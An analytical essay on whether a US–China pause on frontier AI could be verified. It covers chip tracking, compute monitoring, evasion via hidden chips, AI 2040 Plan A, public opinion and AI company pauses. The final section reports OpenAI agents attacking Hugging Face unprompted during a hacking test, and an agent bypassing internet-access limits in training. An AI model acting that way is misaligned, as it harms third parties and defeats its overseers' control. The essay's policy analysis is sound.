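Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to see. Their chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so a big site needs heavy power lines, substations and rows of cooling units, which show up in satellite images. Epoch AI uses these images and public records to estimate the capacity of the largest sites. Outsiders can make such estimates even for a Chinese site, such as Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

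Satellites usually give early warning of a very large site, because it tends to take a year or more to build and they can photograph it many times before anyone switches on a chip. They give less warning if a company fits out an existing factory, which may take only a few months. Watching from space is also hardly intrusive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be very hard to keep secret because it would need massive construction, and that satellites would reveal nothing rivals couldn't already find out.

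Satellite images show a data centre's potential computing capacity, but not how it is being used. From above, a site that trains new models looks much like one that runs existing models for customers, and it is hard to tell which chips are inside. In February, Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relayed a report that the American government believed DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in violation of export controls. The government thought the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but was unsure how DeepSeek had got them. If this is right, American intelligence learned which chips were in the building but did not stop them from getting there.

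### Chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each export-controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips as they leave.

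Chips that have already left the factory are a harder problem. Manufacturers' sales records help, but they may not show where a chip went after a dealer resold it. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China has an uncertainty range wider than the capacity of the largest American data centre. That capacity is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, if Horinger has 7% of it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from MIRI, describes how inspectors could keep track of chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately, but each government would have to admit foreign inspectors to its most valuable sites.

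The other method is to check chips' locations remotely. A trusted server could send a coded message to a chip and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond would mean the chip was no more than 150 kilometres away. This is less intrusive than a visit, but chips would first need better security so that an owner couldn't use one chip to reply in place of another.

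Cameras or location checks might reveal a missing chip within days, while a count every six months could take almost six months to reveal it. But all these methods work only for registered chips. China might leave smuggled chips out of its declaration to protect its smuggling routes, even if it meant to comply. Inspectors who later found such chips would have to decide whether they were evidence of a secret AI project or only of past smuggling.

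### What the chips are doing

If data centres could keep serving customers during a pause, inspectors would need to distinguish that work from training. Belfield describes a simple proposal by Shavit (2023), in which an auditor sends coded challenges to chips chosen at random. If a chip doesn't answer in time, someone may be using it for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, so this is a good way to check that chips are idle, but it can't distinguish training from serving customers.

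Another approach is to limit how quickly machines in a data centre can communicate. During training, the chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, while serving customers mostly requires them to exchange text. If each rack of chips could send only ten megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours.

But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes of such checks would probably be ineffective. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Most of that work looks like serving customers and needs little communication. A developer could do that part openly at a monitored site and complete the training on a small number of hidden chips.

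Inspectors could also wipe the machines' memory regularly to keep a partly trained model from building up there. This method isn't ready either. In an early test, Amodo Design apparently needed about 24 hours to wipe a single rack and still left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched.

A more thorough method is to record what goes into and out of each rack, then repeat a random sample of the computations elsewhere. If the results don't match, the rack was doing something other than what its owner declared. The sample can be small. If a share f of the computations is false and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

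1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one computation in 1,000 is false, repeating 3,000 gives a 95% chance of catching one.

Honest computations would have to match almost every time. If one in 100,000 failed to match because of a harmless fault, checking 3,000 a week would carry a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Inspectors would need a way to investigate a mismatch quietly before telling their government that the other side had cheated. Software exists that makes computations exactly repeatable, and the American company Thinking Machines reports that it slows them by about 5%.

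If the inspectors own the machine that repeats the computations, they can read the program it runs, and so might learn a company's methods or its customers' secrets. Those secrets are safer if the company owns the machine, but then the inspectors can't be sure what the program does. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a computation was correct without revealing it, but at present this takes vastly more computing power than the computation itself.

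*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design meant to protect privacy while resisting a determined cheater. According to the paper, checking only totals, such as the compute that went into a model, would probably not be enough. The design is at an early stage, and the working paper invites critics to look for weaknesses in it before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. So there are plausible designs and some tests of components, but no complete system that rivals could install now.

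### Algorithms, trained models and internal use

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly five to 14 months. Companies don't publish their internal rates, which may now be faster.

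Any fixed cap on compute therefore becomes less strict over time. Governments have often set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. Suppose a treaty banned any larger run. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, then after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ run with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. Negotiators could keep lowering the cap, but they would need to know how quickly algorithms were improving, including the ones that companies kept secret.

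Satellites can't detect a new algorithm. Outsiders may learn of one from a published paper, a departing employee or a sudden improvement in a company's models, but that could take months or years. To learn sooner, inspectors would have to read research code and question staff. Even one sentence from an interview might be more useful to a competitor than a tour of the data centre.

Trained models are also easy to hide and move. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop organised criminals or disloyal employees. A model could leave a monitored building without its owner or the inspectors knowing.

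A company might also use a powerful new model internally for months before releasing it. From outside, this would look like any other use of its chips. Belfield notes that governments often learn what a system can do only after training or even release. Whistleblowers could shorten the delay, and Katzke and Futerman include them among their recommended safeguards. Like American openness in general, whistleblowers would probably help China more than the United States.

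### The verified pause in Plan A

The most detailed proposal for combining such checks is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It uses a story to recommend a course of action rather than to predict events. In the story, an agreement delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Both countries declare their compute and temporarily halt new training runs, probably enforcing the halt by checking that data centres only serve customers. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger systems again under a shared limit that both countries raise at the same rate. Training pauses again around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restarts in 2040.

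*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, describes a system of checks in which the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through manufacturers' records. They would then move nearly all chips to licensed data centres, and each side's auditors could inspect the other's centres. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

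Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. He estimated that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

Companies would also publish nearly everything about how they train models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because researchers everywhere could learn which methods were dangerous and stop using them. Publication would also leave inspectors with fewer secrets to steal. But it would give away much of the American lead. Kokotajlo accepts this because the plan is meant to let other companies and countries catch up.

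#### How much could stay hidden?

Astral Codex Ten writes that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, so the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5% of China's. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is less reassuring. According to a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. That range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that the United States carries out the plan well.

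The scenario gives China about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, so hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding more than a sixth of China's total. Before allowing for the chance of discovery, the project's median estimate of the hidden stock is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, which is more than the largest American data centre holds today.

Such a stock, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would still need a lot of electricity. Belfield expects a frontier training site in 2030 to use five gigawatts for tens of millions of H100-equivalents. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 50 million, the smaller stock would need about 150 to 375 megawatts. The project would have to hide its power supply and cooling or spread them over many sites, and having more sites would give inspectors more chances to find one.

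According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A reader on the project's blog quotes it as giving a covert programme less than a 10% chance of winning, but objects that China might cheat anyway, since slowing America would be a gain even if the secret programme failed. The agreement would slow America whether or not China cheated, so that gain might lead China to sign in bad faith but gives it no reason to risk losing the deal by cheating.

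The AI Futures Project admits that its staff had different intuitions about covert programmes and that substantial uncertainty remains. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another reader asks whether a secret team might leap ahead with an entirely new design, perhaps modelled on the brain. The reply is that such leaps have rarely come from small amounts of compute. This record is reasonable evidence for the next few years but weaker evidence for a pause meant to last until 2040.

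#### Enforcement by destroying data centres

Plan A's main penalty for cheating is called mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that America would place nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would place its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other to keep running. A country that discovered a breach could stop sending the messages and destroy the offender's data centres.

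This threat is necessary because Plan A lets compute grow while it holds back software. Forethought calculates that compute would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The response window in Gan's model shrinks for the same reason, but by much less.

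Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a breach quickly enough, or that a government could then destroy the offender's data centres in time. It doubts even more that the government would choose to. Chips could be rebuilt, so the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, and the offender would retaliate in kind. Fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, would here keep a government from punishing a breach. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because older chips in storage would survive and its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

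Forethought proposes freezing the growth of compute while letting software improve slowly. The AI Futures Project, replying to a similar suggestion, says its plan restricts algorithms because they leak to covert programmes and compute doesn't. In its research post, it also acknowledges that limiting compute would be easier to enforce. Neither side claims to know which version is safer. But Forethought's version has an important advantage for an agreement that depends on early detection, because a breach would take longer to become decisive.

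Other critics think Plan A covers verification better than political decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan describes at length how governments would see all compute but has no procedure for deciding what to do with it. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan assumes a president can quickly compel companies and bind the country for a decade. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening, so they don't treat technical feasibility as enough either.

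### Can verification be far from perfect?

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation. Even if governments had the payoffs Katzke and Futerman assume, this would not settle how much of a secret project the other side would miss. On that question, they argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would need enormous new data centres. They add in a footnote that verification would become harder if distributed training became feasible or if algorithms greatly reduced the size of training runs.

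The claim that such a project would be distinguishable is doubtful. Companies already train frontier systems on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, so a government could divert an existing data centre without building anything, and satellite images would show no change. Keeping military AI away from the largest training sites, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, would make inspections less sensitive, but inspectors would still have to go inside.

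Hidden chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. Suppose a secret project has a fixed fraction of the compute a leading developer uses at the start of a pause. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every h months, and the project benefits from all this progress, it can match the leader's starting capability after h × log₂(1 / fraction) months.

| Hidden compute as a share of the leading developer's | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
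|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| 1.5% | 30 months | 48 months | 85 months |
| 0.1% | 50 months | 80 months | 140 months |

The top row may be the most relevant. A hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute would have 15% as much as a developer with a tenth of the world's compute. At the eight-month rate, the project would match the paused systems in about two years. It would take longer if the pause also slowed algorithmic research, as Plan A intends, and less time if the project's supply of chips grew.

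These times are for matching a system that existed when the pause began. They are much shorter than the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade, which is for creating an intelligence explosion, a much harder task. Matching the older system would still be enough to threaten an agreement if governments cared about being overtaken at all, as they do in Gan's model.

Distributed training, which links many scattered machines, is a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also explains that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for an H100, which costs about $40,000, because they have less memory and lose time communicating. The 0.1% figure is a weak guide to what a state could do, since a government with several medium-sized data centres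 and fast private links would have an easier task than volunteers using the internet.

Katzke and Futerman are therefore right about breaches that require a huge new data centre, which a rival would probably notice even with rather poor monitoring. They are too optimistic about breaches that use existing sites, hidden chips and better algorithms. Their claim is most likely to hold in the first years of an agreement, while a small stock of chips is still too weak to matter.

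### Detection times and the response window

The response window in Gan's example falls from 12 months to less than six over two years. No study has measured how long detection would take, so the times below are rough judgements based on the evidence above. They assume a full inspection system is already running.

| Breach | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Building a huge new data centre | Seen a year or more before it opens | Seen a few months before it opens |
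| Forbidden training at a monitored site | Found within days or weeks | Missed because it looks like permitted work |
| Training on hidden chips | Found within several months | Found after years |
| A secret advance in algorithms | Known within months through a leak | Unknown until someone uses the system |

A government also needs time to act on a finding. Suppose inspectors took three months to discover a hidden cluster, the two governments argued about the evidence for another two, and the leading country then needed two months to restart its own training. A response after seven months would be soon enough at the start of Gan's pause but too late two years into it. Under Plan A, even two weeks might be too long by 2033.

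The time needed to detect hidden chips is the most uncertain of these. Western governments took about 15 years to learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a data centre may be easier to detect because it needs far more electricity than a laboratory. Estimates of six months and three years are both defensible. The response window is also a guess, because it depends on how much a secret project could learn from the leader. Governments could narrow the range of detection times by running trials in which one team conceals a cluster in a friendly country and another tries to find it.

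## What leaders, experts and publics in the two countries believe

Inspectors could count a rival's chips, but they couldn't observe how much its leaders fear AI or value a lead in it. Those beliefs determine whether a government sees the situation as a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and each government also has to guess what the other believes.

Surveys seldom reach the people who decide whether to restrain frontier AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that few studies cover political elites, and mentions only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI, which covered 690 local officials. No comparable survey of Chinese officials seems to exist. Most of the evidence therefore comes from public polls and from what officials and scholars publish.

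### American views on safety and speed

Most Americans prefer caution to speed on AI when asked to choose. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question combined AI safety with data security, so some of the support may have been for data security rather than AI safety.

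Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that in April 2026 most voters wanted stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such limits, which may have influenced its choice of questions, but the result is consistent with the other polls.

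Most Americans also want the United States to lead in AI, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, which drew on a panel of 2,000 people. Support was less intense in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June. In that survey, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

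Few of the voters who said they would accept losing the lead in return for stricter rules were probably picturing a Chinese lead that America could never reverse. If they meant their answer literally, they prefer holding back alone to an unregulated race, which is the opposite of what players prefer in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

Many Americans are also unsure which country is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said America, 18% said neither and 33% weren't sure. But Futurism reported a poll by the British firm Public First in which 51% of Americans said their own country was leading and 24% said China was.

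### Would Americans accept an agreement?

The closest thing to a test of the standard objection is a University of Maryland survey that asked Americans about a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by an international agency. Respondents first read arguments on both sides, including the warning that abstaining could give enemies an advantage. Afterwards, 74% favoured the treaty, down from 81% in 2024, and support differed little by political party. This suggests that many people still support a mutual ban after hearing the objection, though a ban on these weapons would cost the economy far less than a pause in frontier AI.

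Americans' trust in China is much lower. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. People who don't trust China's word might still accept a deal if inspectors could check compliance.

Survey experiments can separate such reasons by changing one feature of a proposal and comparing the answers. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of seven countries, including the United States and China. Each person chose between pairs of invented regulations that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

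Across the seven countries, respondents favored proposals that put safety first over those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. The preference was strong in America. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but too weakly to rule out chance. They preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference and people in the other five countries wanted international rules. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. If leaders resemble these respondents, they are less cautious than polls of the whole public suggest.

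The proposals concerned the use of AI in workplaces, policing and war, rather than the development of stronger systems. They also didn't specify whether a rival would adopt the same rules or whether anyone could verify its compliance. No published experiment seems to vary either condition. Without one, we can't tell Americans who would support a US slowdown alone from those who would support it only if China slowed down too.

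### What Chinese surveys can tell us

The most detailed Chinese figures come from *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a report by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In July and September 2025, CISS asked 2,000 adults online to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each of 17 challenges threatened China. The table shows five of the challenges.

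| Threat to China | Average score | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI and superintelligence | 2.86 | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25% |

Competition with America came first and uncontrolled AI 13th. About 79% of respondents also agreed that America was trying to contain China's development and rise. People who fear America more than AI have less reason to see mutual restraint as the best outcome, and may suspect that an American proposal for a pause is another attempt to contain China.

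But those attitudes can shift. CISS gave some respondents a news report about trade before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. The average was 41 among people who read nothing, 48 after a friendly report, 50 after a neutral one and 35 after a hostile one. Oddly, the neutral report raised ratings more than the friendly one, so the exact sizes of these effects mean little. In the same survey, 85% supported retaliating against American tariffs, which at least suggests that tit-for-tat would be popular.

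These figures need more caution than the American ones. One of CISS's stated aims is to explain China's policy positions abroad, and its report gives incompatible figures for how many people "completely" supported retaliation. Public opinion is also hard to track in an authoritarian state, as Yawei Liu acknowledged when discussing a different survey, of 2,506 mainland adults, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). Liu is a senior adviser at the Carter Center, an American non-profit. Above all, CISS did not ask whether China should slow AI development, alone or together with America, and we have no reliable figure for that.

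Other surveys are suggestive but mixed. A University College London survey found Chinese attitudes to AI "strikingly positive", according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs*. But *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that 60.7% of students at elite Chinese universities in 2024 believed AI would not be developed safely unless China and America cooperated. About a quarter thought it would be safe whatever the two countries did.

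### Is Beijing racing toward AGI?

Many American arguments for racing assume that China is trying to build AGI first. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, sets out the evidence for this. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI in 2020 and adopted measures in 2023 to explore new paths toward AGI. Shanghai started its own AGI programme in 2025. Johnson argues that spreading AI through the economy and pushing the frontier are two parts of one strategy, so evidence of the first doesn't disprove the second.

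Johnson shows convincingly that China wants to lead in AI, but makes a weaker case that AGI is a national target. Johnson counts the "AI+" plan of August 2025 as evidence, but the passages quoted from it are about using large models and AI agents throughout industry and government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, does promise to explore paths to general AI, though a commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* notes that this takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

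Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less dramatic. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the five-year plan's use of the term, unless the term has its broader meaning there. Lu thinks China treats general AI as a kind of infrastructure to build into the whole economy, while America concentrates on making a few models as capable as possible.

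Several American analysts agree that Beijing's priority is the wide use of AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party mainly asks what AI can do for its goals over the next five years. Transformer adds that Beijing has not gathered the country's compute into one national project, which a state racing for AGI would presumably do.

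But China may lack the chips for such a project. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis on efficient models and practical uses partly to American export controls, and notes as exceptions that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* warns that Chinese researchers are testing another route to AGI, through AI agents that learn by interacting with the physical world. So a lack of giant data centres is only moderate evidence about what China wants.

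An agreement's prospects depend heavily on whether China lacks the desire to race or only the means. If Beijing doesn't much want superintelligence, it would give up little by promising not to build it. But if it wants superintelligence and lacks the chips, it might welcome a pause now and break it once its chip factories caught up.

### Fear of AI in China

Chinese officials and scholars have begun to speak more openly about catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took the February 2025 launch of a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes as a sign of this trend. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race makes speed the priority and deepens mistrust, which she considers the main obstacle to cooperation. She doubts that a sweeping agreement is realistic and suggests starting with exchanges on safety tests and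 channels for reporting incidents.

Xiao's fears resemble those of many American experts, but she doesn't propose slower development. In her volume with colleagues, she also writes that no major power wants to fall behind. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, is more pessimistic about military AI. Qi calls it a "classic zero-sum dynamic" in which neither country will make concessions on its own initiative, though both have reason to manage the risk of escalation. These scholars make mild restraint look plausible, but they offer little support for a pause.

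*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing down.

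At about the same time, leaders of Chinese AI companies were talking openly about systems that improve themselves. If Beijing starts to believe in an intelligence explosion, it may see greater danger in advancing alone, which would make the situation more like a stag hunt. But it may also see a far larger prize for whoever achieves one first, which would make it more like a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much Washington thinks a lead is worth

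American officials disagree about this too. According to Transformer, people close to President Biden came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, instead interprets the Biden years as an effort to stay ahead in a race with no visible end. Both accounts could be right if they describe different officials.

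Under President Trump, official language became more combative, but some of his advisers expected less from AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. If victory means market share, a secret Chinese training run is less frightening, because China would still have to win customers. But this definition also gives officials a reason to oppose any rule that slows American companies. By November 2026, Trump himself was saying that superintelligence "may be too super."

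In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that no lead in AI would be decisive. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, rivals soon match each new model, and armed forces may need more than a year to approve one for use. This is good evidence about recent models, but weaker evidence about a system that could rapidly improve itself, which is what believers in a decisive lead have in mind.

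Graylin also prefers the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma as a model, but in his version the stag is superintelligence, and the country that pursues it alone loses while its rival profits from ordinary AI. He accepts the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model for military matters, so someone could agree with him about commerce and still expect the two governments to cheat on security.

### From words to private beliefs

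People who make claims about the other country's aims often benefit from being believed. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Chinese scholars who urge Washington to stop talking about a race also want it to relax its export controls. These motives don't make the claims false, but statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight.

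Polls are even weaker evidence of leaders' private choices. An American president who wanted an agreement could probably find public support for it, but one who wanted to race could cite the majority who value leadership in AI. Chinese leaders face no national election, and the party can shape the news that influences how people answer polls.

The two governments' decisions about chips are better evidence of what they believe. Washington relaxed its controls enough to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and Beijing then restricted purchases to protect its own chip industry. Both choices fit a belief in a long rivalry, in which later rounds matter and threats of retaliation can work. They make little sense for a government that expects the next year or two to settle the contest for good. But these decisions came before the alarm of late 2026, and Washington's November rule on renting chips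 to Chinese companies suggests that some officials now value the American lead more.

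## How AI companies have behaved under their rivals' eyes

The leading AI developers are the closest thing to an ongoing test of restraint among rivals. These few companies release new models every few months, study one another's products as soon as they appear, and repeatedly decide how fast to move. In 2026, several of them temporarily slowed down and publicly explained why.

A company has less to fear from holding back alone than a state does. If it falls behind, it loses customers and staff, but no foreign power can dictate terms to it. It also has a government above it that could enforce a deal with its rivals, though competition law may forbid such a deal and investors may dislike it.

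Companies can also gain from being seen to behave well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the idea but worries that some recruits name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals.

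### Promises before the summer

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). His answer shows that he preferred a general pause to a race (C above R), but players have that preference in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Chang did not ask whether Google would keep to the pause if it could carry on unseen, which would have helped distinguish the two.

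Amodei and Hassabis also discussed the pace of AI development in a joint appearance, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination, and Amodei said that he too would prefer more time. When the moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down, he replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He added that if America stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work that out.

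Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* quotes Amodei's doubt about enforceable agreements at the start, to show why firms struggle to coordinate. In the transcript, the doubt is about China, and Amodei thought American companies could solve their part of the problem.

A month later Anthropic weakened its own promise. The February version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable, dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

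Anthropic's new policy makes a pause depend on how far behind its rivals are. This differs from tit-for-tat, because a rival can't earn Anthropic's restraint by holding back. Rivals could read the policy, but they couldn't see how Anthropic would measure its lead.

### Pauses after accidents

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety work, Heath reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the main pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, starting it on 28 August.

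Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported halting outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspending some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, described a pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

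These pauses are weak evidence about cooperation. Each company stopped to repair its own systems and would have had reason to do so even without competitors, because a developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and new regulation. Neither company asked for anything in return. The pauses do show that a leading developer can stop part of its work for weeks and remain among the leaders.

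OpenAI may also have given up less than it appears. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September, heavy use of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had strained its computing capacity so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips that are not training a model can sometimes serve customers instead, though OpenAI has not said whether it used them that way.

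Rivals knew about the pauses mainly because the companies announced them. OpenAI also had trouble seeing what its rivals were doing, and in its November statement it complained of making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

No other company clearly reciprocated when OpenAI stopped. Anthropic's summer pause had its own causes, and its models led the Artificial Analysis index in October and again in late November. But a new model takes many months to develop, so these releases don't show that Anthropic sped up because OpenAI had stopped.

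### A pledge that a rival matched

By early September OpenAI wanted others to slow down too. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) covered its appeals on 9 September. Two days later Siddiqui relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though a consensus might be hard to reach. Under such a pause, each company would have held back in exchange for the others doing the same, but OpenAI paused alone later that month.

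On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, who would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

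Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for anyone else. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the company would let the evaluators publish their main findings, including what access they had received, without company edits. Altman replied the same day, calling the evaluators "a great idea" and promising that OpenAI would do the same (post reproduced in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

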